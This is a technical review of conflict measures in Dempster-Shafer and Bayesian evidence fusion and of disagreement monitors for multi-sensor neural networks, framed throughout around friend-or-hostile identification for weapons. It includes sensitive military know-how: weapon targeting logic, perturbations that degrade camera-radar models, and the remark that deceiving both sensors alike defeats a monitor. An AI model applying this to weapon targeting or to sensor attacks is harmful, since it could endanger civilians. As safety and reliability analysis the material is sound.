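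A low K isn't necessarily safe either. Ma, Zhan and Jiang's *A Measurement for Essential Conflict in Dempster-Shafer Theory* gives an example that, adapted to target identification, has two sources that each assign 0.8 to hostile. One assigns its remaining 0.2 to friend, and the other assigns it to neutral. K is only 0.36, but Dempster's rule returns hostile with certainty. Friend drops to zero, and because the rule multiplies the assigned values, no later report can raise it, including any number of valid IFF replies.

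Ma and colleagues call this essential conflict. It occurs when one report puts belief on a set that overlaps none of the sets in the other report, and software can check for it before combining the reports. Ma and colleagues contrast it with a pair of reports in which one gives 0.9 to friend and 0.1 to hostile and the other reverses the numbers. K is 0.82, but combining the two gives an even split, a reasonable result that later evidence can still change.

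Reserving a little belief for ignorance keeps the combined belief from becoming irreversible. If both sources that favour hostile lower their belief in it from 0.8 to 0.78 and put 0.02 on the full set, the combined belief in hostile is about 0.987. That may still be too high for two sources that each gave it 0.78, but a later friendly report can now lower it.

### Measuring distance instead

If K confuses doubt with disagreement, a natural alternative is to measure how far apart the reports are. Klein (2018), in *Complementary Lipschitz continuity results for the distribution of intersections or unions*, describes Jousselme's distance as the most popular such measure:

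d = √[½ (m₁ − m₂)ᵀ D (m₁ − m₂)]

Here m₁ and m₂ list the masses on every possible set, and D is a table of how similar the sets are. The similarity of two sets is the number of identities they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, friend and hostile have a similarity of 0, and friend and the full set have a similarity of 1/3.

For the IFF and behaviour reports, the differences are 0.7 for friend, −0.6 for hostile and −0.1 for the full set, and the formula gives a distance of 0.65. Identical reports always have a distance of zero, so auto-conflict disappears. But a report of total ignorance is 0.82 away from one that is certain the target is hostile, even though the two don't contradict each other. A weapon that used this distance as an alarm could stop whenever cloud blocked a camera.

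The distance can also understate a real contradiction. *A correlation coefficient of belief functions* (Jiang, 2016) gives an example in which one report divides its belief evenly between two identities and another divides its belief evenly between two different ones. The reports have no identity in common, so K is 1, but the distance is only 0.71. With three identities in each report, it falls to 0.58. A classifier that spreads its belief over several aircraft types would therefore appear to contradict another source less than a classifier that names a single type, even when both rule out every type the other source reports.

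Jiang's own measure avoids this by using a correlation. It multiplies the masses of every pair of sets by their similarity and adds up the results to give c(m₁, m₂), then calculates

k_r = 1 − c(m₁, m₂) ÷ √[c(m₁, m₁) × c(m₂, m₂)]

This measure is always 1 when the reports have no identity in common, and it is 0.61 for the IFF and flight behaviour reports. But it is still 0.67 when one report expresses ignorance and the other certainty.

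### Combining K with a second measure

Jiang also describes a proposal by Liu that keeps K but requires a second sign of conflict. Each report first becomes a set of betting probabilities, in which a set's mass is divided equally among its members. IFF's 0.3 on the full set adds 0.1 to each identity, so its betting probability for friend is 0.8. The behaviour report gives friend 0.4 ÷ 3, or 0.13. The betting distance is the largest difference between the two reports for any identity or group of identities:

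difBetP = max |BetP₁(A) − BetP₂(A)|

The betting distance in this case is 0.67, so Liu's pair is (0.42, 0.67). The reports count as conflicting only if both numbers exceed a chosen threshold. Two reports that each spread belief evenly have a K of 0.67 but a betting distance of zero, so they don't count as conflicting. Neither do a report of complete ignorance and a report of certainty, which have a betting distance of 0.67 but a K of zero. The result still depends on the threshold, since the IFF and behaviour reports conflict at 0.4 but not at 0.5.

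Martin (2017), in *Conflict management in information fusion with belief functions*, requires a conflict measure to satisfy five conditions. It must never be negative, must be zero for identical reports, must not depend on the order of the reports, and must stay between 0 and 1. The fifth condition is that conflict is zero if, and only if, one report is included in the other, in the sense that one is a vaguer version of the other. His measure reduces Jousselme's distance according to the degree of inclusion:

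Conf = (1 − δ) × d

The strict version of δ is based on all pairs made of one set from each report. It is the proportion of pairs in which the first report's set lies inside the second's, or the proportion in the reverse direction if that is larger. The IFF report contains the sets {friend} and the full set, and the behaviour report contains {hostile} and the full set. Two of the four pairs qualify in either direction, so δ is 0.5 and the conflict is 0.33.

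Martin also defines a lighter version, which tests only whether each set lies inside at least one set of the other report. This is a poor choice for a weapon because every set lies inside the full set, so any two reports that put some belief on the full set, to represent ignorance, have a conflict of zero. The conflict would be zero even if one source put 0.99 on friend and the other put 0.99 on hostile, as long as each put its remaining 0.01 on the full set.

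Daniel, in *A Comparison of Plausibility Conflict and of Conflict Based on Amount*, criticises Martin's inclusion condition as ad hoc and says that Liu's pair fails to capture the nature of conflict. He separates the conflict inside each report from the conflict between them. His measure, plausibility conflict, scales each report's plausibilities to add to 1. It then considers only the identities whose scaled plausibility is above an even share in one report and below it in the other. The conflict is half the sum of the differences between the two reports for these identities, capped at K. In the IFF case, friend and hostile both qualify, and the conflict is 0.39.

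### Axioms and a recent proposal

Destercke and Burger published a set of requirements for conflict measures in 2013. As Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Dempster-Shafer Evidence Fusion with Chaos-Conflict Measurement and Historical-Experience Weighting*, present them, a measure should:

- stay between 0 and 1;
- give the same value whichever report comes first;
- fall as one report moves closer to the other;
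- reach its extreme values only in clear-cut cases;
- stay the same when someone divides an identity into finer categories.

The last requirement matters in practice because military lists of aircraft types change. Jousselme's distance doesn't meet the requirement. If the designer splits "hostile" into "hostile fighter" and "hostile bomber", the distance between the IFF and behaviour reports changes from 0.65 to 0.67, although neither sensor has reported anything new.

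Li and colleagues propose a "chaos-conflict" measure that combines disagreement with each report's own uncertainty. It starts from an association score:

k(m₁, m₂) = Σ m₁(A) m₂(B) × 2|A∩B| ÷ [|A| |B| (|A| + |B|)]

The vertical bars give the number of identities in a set, so vague sets count for less. The conflict is then

1 − k(m₁, m₂) ÷ [1 − k(m₁, m₂) + k(m₁, m₁) k(m₂, m₂)]

This gives 0.92 for IFF against flight behaviour. The table compares it with the other measures.

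| Measure | Two identical even spreads | Two ignorant reports | Ignorance against certain hostile | Certain friend against certain hostile | IFF against behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Jousselme's distance | 0 | 0 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.65 |
| Liu's pair (K, betting distance) | 0.67, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0.67 | 1, 1 | 0.42, 0.67 |
| Jiang's correlation measure | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.61 |
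| Martin's measure, strict version | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Daniel's plausibility conflict | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.39 |
| Li and colleagues' measure | 0.57 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 1 | 0.92 |

The new measure gives two uninformative reports a conflict of 0.88. This may be useful in a program that checks whether the evidence is good enough for a decision, but it makes the measure a bad detector of contradictions, because a weapon must distinguish sensors that disagree from sensors that can't see.

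Dividing a category into finer ones can change the measure, although Li and colleagues also offer a proof that it doesn't. If two sources are both certain that a target is hostile, their conflict is 0. If the designer divides "hostile" into "fighter" and "bomber" and neither source can tell which the target is, the same two reports have a conflict of 0.69.

Their experiments used 16 public datasets from fields such as medicine and biology, with three decision trees as the sources. The complete method was right 87.0 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.3 per cent for Dempster's rule. But the method also learned from past errors which source to trust in which conditions, and removing that part reduced performance more than removing any other. The results are therefore stronger evidence for the value of a source's track record than for the value of the conflict measure.

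Martin's strict measure and Daniel's plausibility conflict do best in the table, but neither would have given much warning of the false certainty that Ma and colleagues describe, where two sources each put 0.8 on hostile. Martin's strict measure gives that pair 0.15 and Daniel's gives it 0, because the reports really are similar. The danger comes from how Dempster's rule treats the zeros in them, so a weapon needs a separate check for that.

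### Discounting a source

Once the computer has found a conflict, it can reduce the weight of a source it distrusts. Discounting multiplies each of the source's masses by a reliability α between 0 and 1 and moves the rest to the full set:

m′(A) = α m(A) for every set A except the full set

m′(full set) = 1 − α + α m(full set)

If both sources in Zadeh's example have a reliability of 0.9, the combined result is friend 0.47, hostile 0.47, neutral 0.01 and undecided 0.05. The false certainty disappears because neither source now rules out any identity completely.

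The reliability can come from trials, in which engineers count how often a sensor confuses each type of aircraft with another. Where no such data exist, Martin suggests calculating it from the conflict itself:

α = (1 − Conf^λ)^(1/λ)

The designer chooses λ. With λ = 2 and a Jousselme distance of 0.65, the IFF and behaviour reports both get a reliability of 0.76. With only two sources, the distance is the same for both, so the method can't identify the faulty one, just as comparing two radars' ranges can't show which is wrong.

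A third source changes this. If an off-board track assigns 0.6 to friend and 0.4 to the full set, the average distance from the other sources is 0.37 for IFF, 0.34 for the off-board track and 0.63 for flight behaviour. Their reliabilities become 0.93, 0.94 and 0.78. This method is a form of voting, so it will penalise the only correct source if the other two share an error.

Discounting can also remove the warning. When both reports are discounted to a reliability of 0.76, the K between IFF and flight behaviour falls from 0.42 to 0.24, even though the aircraft is no less suspicious. A designer who wants to use K as a warning should calculate it from the original reports.

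### Redistributing the conflict

Other rules keep the reports as they are and change where the conflicting mass goes. Yager's rule moves it to the full set, treating the contradiction as ignorance. The Dubois–Prade rule moves each conflicting product to the set of identities involved, so a contradiction between friend and hostile becomes belief in "friend or hostile". PCR6, a rule by Martin and Osswald, splits each product among the identities involved, in proportion to their masses. In the IFF case, friend gets 0.7 ÷ 1.3 of the 0.42 of conflicting mass and hostile gets 0.6 ÷ 1.3.

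| Rule | Friend | Hostile | Friend or hostile | Undecided | Empty set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.48 | 0.31 | – | 0.21 | – |
| Yager | 0.28 | 0.18 | – | 0.54 | – |
| Dubois–Prade | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.12 | – |
| PCR6 | 0.51 | 0.37 | – | 0.12 | – |
| Simple average | 0.35 | 0.30 | – | 0.35 | – |
| No redistribution | 0.28 | 0.18 | – | 0.12 | 0.42 |

Yager's rule is cautious, but its result doesn't distinguish a contradiction from two vague reports. The Dubois–Prade result is more informative for a weapon, because it shows that the sources disagree about whether the target is friend or hostile, and the decision to fire depends on that. PCR6 leaves less belief undecided than Dempster's rule does, so the conflict is even harder to see in its result. On Zadeh's numbers, however, PCR6 assigns almost exactly half the belief to friend and half to hostile, which is much better than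 concluding with certainty that the target is neutral, as Dempster's rule does.

Daniel recommends averaging when sources are highly dependent, because Dempster's rule would count the same evidence twice. Ma and colleagues point out that the other replacements for Dempster's rule usually take more computation, and that some give different results depending on the order in which reports arrive. Two ships that received the same reports in a different order could then assign different identities to the same aircraft.

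### Leaving the conflict on the empty set

The last row of the table comes from the transferable belief model, which Philippe Smets published in 1990. The model leaves K on the empty set, which contains none of the listed identities. Smets interpreted this to mean that the true identity may not be on the list, which is known as the open-world assumption.

Farrell uses this model for combat identification. In his version of Zadeh's example, one doctor diagnoses a migraine and the other an allergy, and each allows a 1 per cent chance of a stroke. The model assigns 0.9999 of the belief to the empty set, which Farrell takes to mean that the patient has something neither doctor considered. Dempster's rule would assign all of the belief to a stroke.

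Treating conflict as a sign that the object isn't on the list makes more sense for aircraft types than for allegiances. If a radar classifier reports a fighter and a camera classifier reports a helicopter, the object may be a new type of drone that neither was trained on. But almost every aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral, so a contradiction about allegiance is more likely to mean that a source is wrong or that the reports describe two different aircraft. The number assigned to the empty set is the same in all these cases, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

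Mass on the empty set also never decreases as the system adds more reports, because the intersection of the empty set with any other set is empty. Over a long track, small amounts of conflict accumulate until nearly all the belief is on the empty set, so an alarm threshold that works for two reports would be far too low for 20.

The model offers no protection if the weapon ignores the mass on the empty set when it makes a decision. Smets's method converts the masses to betting probabilities before a decision, dividing by one minus the mass on the empty set. In Zadeh's example, this divides 0.0001 by 0.0001 again, so the betting probability of neutral is 1. Martin criticizes the conversion in general for ultimately hiding the conflict. The weapon would have to check the mass on the empty set first and skip the conversion if that mass was too high.

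### Combat identification with belief functions

Real identification systems rarely use only three labels. Farrell gives the example of Link 16, which classifies objects at three levels: a category such as air or surface, a platform such as fighter or destroyer, and a specific type such as the F-16. Mass functions can represent these levels as nested sets. The set "fighter" contains "F-16", so if a radar reports "fighter" and a camera reports "F-16", K is zero and the combined report is "F-16".

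Farrell also changes the combination rule when it is uncertain whether two reports belong to the same track. The system normally keeps only the identities that both reports allow, but in this case it keeps every identity that either report allows. Combining the IFF and behaviour reports this way gives 0.42 to "friend or hostile" and 0.58 to the full set, which avoids a false conclusion but loses most of the information in both reports.

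When two tracks cross, Farrell's method mixes their identity estimates and assigns the mixture to both, because either track could now belong to either aircraft. Suppose an enemy aircraft and a civilian one cross and then separate. If new evidence identifies one as civilian, the method labels the other as the enemy. Farrell presents this as a way to speed up targeting, but a single wrong report can also make the method label the civilian aircraft hostile, even though no sensor reported anything hostile about it.

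Several earlier papers developed the underlying methods. *Target identification based on the transferable belief model interpretation of Dempster-Shafer model* (Delmotte and Smets, 2004) shows how to turn the likelihood of a measurement under each identity into a mass function. Ristic and Smets (2005) let sources supply uncertain rules, such as "if the radar emission is of this kind, the aircraft is probably one of these two types". In another 2005 paper, they found that a classifier based on belief functions made more cautious decisions when engineers had only partial knowledge of how each class of target would appear to the sensors.

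Conflict can also help with association. Ristic and Smets (2006) match identity declarations to known objects by finding the most plausible overall assignment. A simple version uses 1 − K as the plausibility that a declaration belongs to an object. Suppose track A has 0.7 on friend, track B has 0.6 on hostile, and each has its remaining mass on the full set. Two declarations then arrive, one with 0.8 on hostile and one with 0.9 on friend. Assigning the hostile declaration to A and the friendly one to B has a plausibility of (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.54), or 0.20. The reverse assignment has no conflict and a plausibility of 1, so the software chooses it.

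*Global cost of assignment in the TBM framework* (Ristic and Smets, 2007) extends the approach to cases where the number of objects is unknown and some reports are missing or false. These methods are useful in a crowded sky, but they weaken K as an alarm for the same reason that a gate weakens a test on positions: the software has already chosen the matches that make the reports look consistent. If a hostile declaration belongs to track A, it is evidence that A's friendly label is wrong, but the software may match it to another track because it conflicts with that label.

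### NATO's process and the Bayesian alternative

NATO has standardised a Bayesian method instead. Its *Identification Data Combining Process* (2009, since replaced by a later edition) includes rules for deciding an identity category, exchanging data between platforms and fusing sources that depend on each other. Stroscher and Schneider's *Comprehensive Approach to Improve Identification Capabilities* describes a prototype for aircraft, based on a draft of the standard, that recommends an identity to the operator and explains why.

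Bodenmüller's *Bayesian Multi-sensor Data Fusion for Target Identification* sets out how to calculate the probability of each identity from several sources. Each source makes a declaration, such as "valid reply". One table gives the probability of that declaration for each class of object that the source can distinguish. A second table links those classes to the identities that all the platforms use. For IFF, the source might distinguish aircraft with a working coded transponder from those without one. If 95 per cent of friendly aircraft have one, and 95 per cent of those reply correctly, the probability of a valid reply from a friend is about 0.90. For each identity, the system multiplies the likelihoods from all the sources together and by the prior probability, then scales the results to add up to 1.

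The scaling raises the same problem as in Dempster's rule. When every source assigns all its mass to single identities and the prior probabilities are equal, the two methods give identical results. Farrell therefore criticises both for choosing the identity that best fits the evidence even if none fits it well. Peri's *Approaches to Multisensor Data Fusion* describes a test system at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory that uses both kinds of method to combine declarations of aircraft type.

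A Bayesian system can recover the warning by calculating how surprising the reports are under its own model. The probability of getting declarations D₁ and D₂ together is

P(D₁, D₂) = Σ P(identity) × P(D₁ | identity) × P(D₂ | identity)

and the surprise is −log₂ of this probability, in bits. Suppose that a third of aircraft have each allegiance, and that two independent classifiers have the same error rates. Each labels 99 per cent of friendly and hostile aircraft correctly and calls the rest neutral. Each calls 1 per cent of neutral aircraft friendly and another 1 per cent hostile. If one classifier reports a friend and the other an enemy, the model's only explanation is a neutral aircraft that both got wrong. That should happen once in 30,000 aircraft, a surprise of about 15 bits. If both report a friend, the surprise is 1.6 bits.

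High surprise doesn't always mean conflict, since two correct reports of something rare are surprising as well. If only one aircraft in 10,000 were hostile and the rest were split evenly between friendly and neutral, two hostile labels would have a surprise of almost 13 bits. Comparing the joint probability with the probabilities of the separate reports avoids this confusion:

conflict = log₂ [P(D₁) × P(D₂) ÷ P(D₁, D₂)]

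A positive value means that the reports appear together less often than unrelated reports would. The value is 11.7 bits when one classifier reports a friend and another reports an enemy, and −2.5 bits for the two hostile labels, because they support each other.

The designer can also include sensor failure among the possible explanations. Suppose each classifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and a failed classifier gives labels at random. If one classifier labels the target friendly and the other labels it hostile, the probability that at least one has failed is about 87 per cent. The identity probabilities become 43 per cent friend, 43 per cent hostile and 14 per cent neutral, whereas the model without failures gave neutral a probability of 100 per cent.

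This is easier to interpret than K because it is the probability of a fault, while K only measures how badly the reports fit together. But it depends heavily on the assumed failure rate. If the designer sets that rate at 1 in 100,000, the same two labels imply only a 6 per cent chance of a failure, and the system again calculates a probability of about 94 per cent that the aircraft is neutral.

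## Disagreement between neural networks that read different sensors

A neural network, a program that learns a task from examples, can combine data from several sensors into one identity report, but measuring conflict requires at least two reports. If a network reads radar and camera data together and labels an aircraft hostile, the label doesn't show whether both kinds of data supported it.

### Where the data merge

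*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs for combining sensor data. Early fusion joins raw or lightly processed data before the network analyses them, for example by adding radar readings to a camera image as an extra colour channel. Mid-level fusion converts each sensor's data separately into features, the internal numbers that represent things like edges and shapes, then merges the features. Late fusion keeps the data separate until near the output.

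In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) describe a stricter form of late fusion, in which each sensor has its own complete detector and software matches the detected objects afterwards. Only this form produces a separate result for each sensor, so that the results can be compared. The one late-fusion model that Zhou and colleagues tested merges radar and camera features shortly before the output, so it still produces a single result.

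Software can also discard each network's separate output. The late-fusion drone detector in *Early versus Late RGB-Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026) runs one model on visible images and another on infrared, then keeps only the higher of their two confidence scores, so scores of 0.9 and 0.2 give the same result as two scores of 0.9.

Designers have good reason to merge features because the combination can contain information that neither sensor provides alone. In *AVID*, Raghavan, Rao and Sethu Selvi (2026) studied paired visible and infrared images of distant birds and drones. For targets 12 to 16 pixels across, they calculated an upper limit on the error rate of a simple statistical model that distinguishes birds from drones. The limit was 14.8 per cent with visible features, 19.8 per cent with infrared features and 4.6 per cent with both.

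A weapon can keep this benefit and still compare its sensors if its network has an additional output for each sensor. Doorenbos, Vu and colleagues (2026) report in *Modality-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection for Multi-Modal Action Recognition* that engineers can add such outputs even to an already trained network.

Comparing internal features is harder, because features from different sensors have no common unit and some layers dilute the effect of a fault. *Layer-Specific Lipschitz Modulation for Fault-Tolerant Multimodal Representation Learning* (Altinses and Schwung, 2026) analyses layers with random weights. If every output depends on every input, a fault in a few inputs spreads thinly across all the outputs. In a convolutional layer, where each output depends on a small neighbourhood of inputs, the fault stays concentrated. Altinses and Schwung also note that making a network better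 at correcting faults often makes it worse at detecting them. A network that compensates for a failing camera may therefore hide the failure from the weapon's monitor.

A monitor can also predict one sensor's data from the others and treat a large prediction error as a possible fault. *Robust Fault Detection in Mechanical Multimodal Time Series via Self-Supervised Cross-Modal Reconstruction* (2026) trains such a model only on data from healthy machinery, so it needs no examples of faults. But the method can only check information that the sensors share; an image of an aircraft, for example, gives little information about its exact range.

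### How often working sensors disagree

Separate detectors often disagree even when nothing is broken. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, ran a camera detector and a lidar detector on 187,544 labelled objects from nuScenes, a public collection of driving data. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses.) Both detectors found 37.8 per cent of the objects, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, and both missed 31.2 per cent. An alarm set to sound whenever only one detector found an object would go off for 45 per cent of the objects that at least one detector found.

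Some of these disagreements are predictable. The camera detector was the only one to find 16.8 per cent of traffic cones but 2.9 per cent of trucks, because a small object returns few laser pulses. A monitor could allow for this by learning how often each detector finds each type of object at each distance. Cao and colleagues trained a model to predict which detectors would find an object. It scored 0.81 for objects that both detectors missed but 0.45 for objects that only the camera detector found, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness.

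The figures also show how often both detectors miss the same object, which leaves a monitor that compares only detections with no disagreement to report. The camera detector missed 53.6 per cent of objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8 per cent. Both missed 31 per cent, compared with the roughly 21 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Beyond 50 metres, both missed 58 per cent.

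Misalignment adds false disagreements, especially for small targets. In a sample of 264 image pairs, Raghavan and colleagues estimated that the visible and infrared views were shifted by more than half the target's width in 26.1 per cent of pairs and by more than its full width in 16.3 per cent. If both detectors draw a perfect square box around a drone, a shift of half its width leaves the boxes sharing at most a third of their combined area. Software that required them to share at least half would treat them as two objects. The estimates describe the shift of the whole image, so the error at the drone may differ.

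### Camera and radar under attack

Zhou and colleagues tested how wrong data from one sensor affect the output of five models that combine camera and radar data. RADIANT and CRN detect objects, while RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and DORN estimate the distance to each part of the scene. The researchers altered nuScenes data from one sensor at a time.

The eight camera perturbations were three ordinary blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral), four motion blurs (vertical, horizontal, radial and rotational) and the distortion from an extra lens in front of the camera. The three radar perturbations changed the measured distances, added false points or removed real ones. None required knowledge of a model's internal workings.

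The table shows the change from each model's normal performance. Detection is measured by mean average precision, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections, so a fall means worse performance. A rise in the average distance error means less accurate estimates.

| Model | Weakest vertical blur | Strongest vertical blur | 200% error in radar distances | 70% of radar points removed | 50% false radar points added |
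|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RADIANT (detection) | −20% | −25% | −4% | −3% | −2% |
| CRN (detection) | −14% | −25% | −8% | −3% | −7% |
| RC-PDA (distance) | +48% | +175% | +21% | +4% | +2% |
| Cam&mmWave (distance) | +251% | +412% | +13% | +3% | +2% |
| DORN (distance) | +104% | +333% | +17% | +2% | +1% |

The paper has two sets of camera results for RC-PDA, and the table uses the one with the lower starting error. The normal scores also differ between the camera and radar experiments (CRN starts at 0.473 in one and 0.575 in the other), so each percentage is relative only to the model's own starting value in that experiment.

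At its strongest setting, each of the eight camera perturbations reduced detection scores by 21 to 26 per cent. These figures may understate the damage, because the researchers altered only the front camera's images and nuScenes cars have six cameras. Under most of the strong blurs, RADIANT's score levelled off at almost exactly 0.27. If the score also covered the other five cameras, the front camera may have been contributing almost nothing by then.

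Zhou and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to how the models use radar. A camera supplies dense detail and a radar only scattered points, so the models depend mainly on the image. They typically propose objects from the image, then keep only the radar points that match a proposal. This protects them from false radar points, but they may also discard a correct radar echo from an object the camera missed. A weapon built this way could discard the evidence that its sensors disagree before producing an output, as happens when a tracking gate rejects a report. Its monitor would therefore need to count the discarded radar points.

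The severity of a blur and the severity of a loss of radar points can't be measured on a common scale, so the experiment doesn't show that cameras are generally the weaker sensor. The pattern also depends on the sensors and the design. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) reports only a limited change in drone detection when either the visible or the infrared image was blurred. The blur's width was set to 15 pixels. That was the mildest Gaussian setting in the camera-radar study, where it reduced detection scores by about 7 per cent.

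### A proposed measure of disagreement

Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing the distances that the camera and radar give for the same point:

e = |d_c − d_r| ÷ (σ_c + σ_r + ε)

Here d_c and d_r are the camera and radar distances, σ_c and σ_r are their uncertainties, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the camera network estimates that a car is 40 metres away with an uncertainty of 3 metres, and the radar network estimates 46 metres with an uncertainty of 0.5 metres, then e is 1.7.

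The formula adds the uncertainties directly instead of taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which makes the test less sensitive. If the two uncertainties are equal, a threshold of 3 on e corresponds to 4.2 standard deviations. The researchers also suggest comparing the two sensors' maps of occupied space, and comparing the speed measured by radar with motion in the images.

They did not test these measures, so the study gives no detection or false-alarm rates for them. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception and listed the absence of defences that account for consistency between sensors as one of the field's main gaps.

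Zhou and colleagues note that a large e, like any gap between two sensors, doesn't by itself show which sensor is responsible. They suggest predicting the current scene from earlier ones and checking which sensor departs from the prediction. This could work for a sudden fault. But the prediction would come from earlier merged outputs, which, in the models they tested, depend mainly on the camera. If a camera fault grew slowly, the prediction could include the same error, and the radar would then appear faulty.

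### Tests of learned monitors

*Uncertainty-Aware Multimodal Anti-UAV Detection via Evidential Fusion and Conflict-Discounted Belief Aggregation* (Suttorp, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tested a conflict measure on paired visible and infrared videos of drones. Each detector divided its belief among "drone", "background" and "uncertain". The software multiplied the contradictory beliefs together, as in the conflict coefficient K, and reduced the confidence assigned to both detectors when the result was high.

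Using both sensors improved the accuracy score to 0.670, from 0.604 for infrared alone and 0.598 for visible light alone. But reducing confidence when the sensors conflicted made no measurable difference compared with simple averaging, because the measured conflict was almost always near zero. One reason was that the software recorded a missed detection as complete uncertainty. If the visible detector puts 0.9 on "drone" and the infrared detector finds nothing, the conflict is 0.9 × 0 = 0. If the infrared detector should have found a drone in those conditions, a designer could record its miss as, for example, 0.8 on "background", which would raise the conflict to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

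The researchers also checked whether the combined uncertainty could identify frames in which the system had located the drone badly. They used the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failure has a higher warning score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect warning gives 1. The combined uncertainty, a general measure of doubt about whether a drone was there, scored 0.626. The detectors' own estimates of uncertainty in the drone's position, which were designed for this specific failure, did better, with a score of 0.739.

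A weapon may also encounter objects unlike any in its training data. *Extremely Simple Multimodal Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-Distribution Detection and Segmentation* (2025) credits earlier work with identifying disagreement between predictions as a key sign of unfamiliar input. Doorenbos and colleagues found that such disagreement was a weak sign by itself. They worked with clips of human actions, using one network for the video and another for optical flow, which is the apparent motion between frames. The two streams therefore did not come from independent sensors.

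Their alternative score measures how far the merged prediction is from a weighted sum of the separate predictions. The two match closely on familiar clips, so a large mismatch suggests an unfamiliar clip. In two tests, the share of unfamiliar clips that went undetected was 9.9 and 16.0 percentage points lower with this score than with disagreement alone.

The full detector also used the network's internal features and ordinary outputs. With the threshold set so that 5 per cent of familiar clips caused a false alarm, it detected an average of 60.3 per cent of clips from four unfamiliar datasets, compared with 54.1 per cent for the best earlier method. The comparison between streams may have contributed little to this result. In a separate test of the components on one of those datasets, the full detector missed 41.6 per cent of unfamiliar clips, and without the comparison it missed 41.7 per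 cent.

*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) reports that when a network makes a mistake, its merged prediction is usually less confident than its single-stream predictions. A monitor could treat that drop in confidence as another warning sign, but its usefulness would depend on how often the drop also occurs when the network is correct.

An alarm with a good AUROC can still perform poorly at its chosen threshold. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) reports an industrial inspection test in which the AUROC varied by only about 0.006 between training runs, but the proportion of defects detected at the chosen threshold ranged from 45.5 to 87.9 per cent. A weapon's designers would therefore need to measure detection and false alarms at the actual threshold, and do so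 again whenever they retrained the network.

### Comparing confidence scores

A network's confidence scores are calibrated if they match how often the network is right, so that labels scored 0.8 are correct 80 per cent of the time. Suppose a camera network labels an aircraft a fighter with a score of 0.95, and an infrared network gives the same label a score of 0.75. If the infrared network is calibrated but the camera network's labels scored 0.95 are right only 75 per cent of the time, both networks support the label equally strongly, and the gap of 0.20 comes from the camera network's overconfidence.

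Engineers can correct this by comparing scores with the true labels on images that the network did not train on. One common method divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. With a constant of 2.7, a score of 0.95 falls to 0.75, because its log-odds drop from 2.94 to 1.09.

Two networks can each be calibrated on their own data and still give different scores for equivalent evidence. Suppose the evidence is three times as likely to come from a hostile aircraft as from a friendly one. A network's score for "hostile" should then be 0.75 if half the aircraft in its data are hostile, but 0.25 if only one in ten is. A monitor has to adjust for this difference in proportions before it compares the scores.

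Calibration also doesn't ensure that a score will identify individual errors. A network that gives every label a score of 0.67 and is right 67 per cent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help find the wrong labels. In the drone experiment by Suttorp and colleagues, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was only 5.7 percentage points, but the same uncertainty measure was poor at identifying drones that had been located inaccurately.

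The uncertainties in the distance formula need the same check. If the camera network reports an uncertainty of 1 metre when its typical error is 3 metres, the 6-metre gap in the earlier example gives an e of 4.0 instead of 1.7. *TRIM* (2026) points out that a detector may produce no score for an object it misses, a problem that calibration can't solve.

### From road data to weapons

These designs should lose contradictions in weapons too, because the loss comes from how the software works. A merged output hides which sensor supported it, and recording a miss as ignorance sets the conflict to zero, whether the target is a car or an aircraft. The error rates transfer much less well. The driving detectors missed most objects beyond 50 metres, while a ship's sensors may follow an aircraft at 20 kilometres. The drone videos are closer to a weapon's task, but a drone was present in about 94 per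 cent of the visible frames and 99 per cent of the infrared ones, so they provide little evidence about false alarms in an empty sky.

The researchers also chose the perturbations themselves. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing any future monitor on types of damage absent from its training. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* lists several that their experiments did not include, such as a processing delay that makes a radar output an outdated list of targets, or a cracked lens that lets in moisture. The delayed list may look normal otherwise, so a monitor trained to detect blur or missing points could miss it.

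The rarity of corrupted pictures makes alarms less reliable here too. If 1 picture in 1,000 was corrupted, a monitor with the 60 per cent detection rate and 5 per cent false-alarm rate from the action-recognition test would give only about 1 correct alarm in every 84.

Road users rarely try to fool a car's sensors, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which a weapon's networks perform worst. Networks trained on the same kinds of images may share those weaknesses. If an enemy deceives both sensors in the same way, the monitor has no disagreement to detect.

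## When sensors fail together and agree

A comparison between sensors can reveal an error only if at least one sensor doesn't share it. A majority vote among three sensors that are each wrong 1 per cent of the time fails about once in 3,400 votes, but only if the sensors fail independently. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes several sensors fail together.

### The beta-factor model

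Fleming introduced a simple way to allow for shared failures in *A Reliability Model for Common Mode Failures in Redundant Safety Systems* (1975), which dealt with nuclear reactors. His beta-factor model splits each source's failure probability *p* into two parts. A fraction β of the failures come from causes that affect every source at once, and the rest are independent. For a majority vote among three sources, this gives approximately

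P(vote fails) = βp + 3[(1 − β)p]²

If *p* is 1 per cent and β is 10 per cent, the result is 0.001 + 3 × 0.009², or about 0.12 per cent, which is four times the figure for independent sources.

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Three sources | Five sources |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

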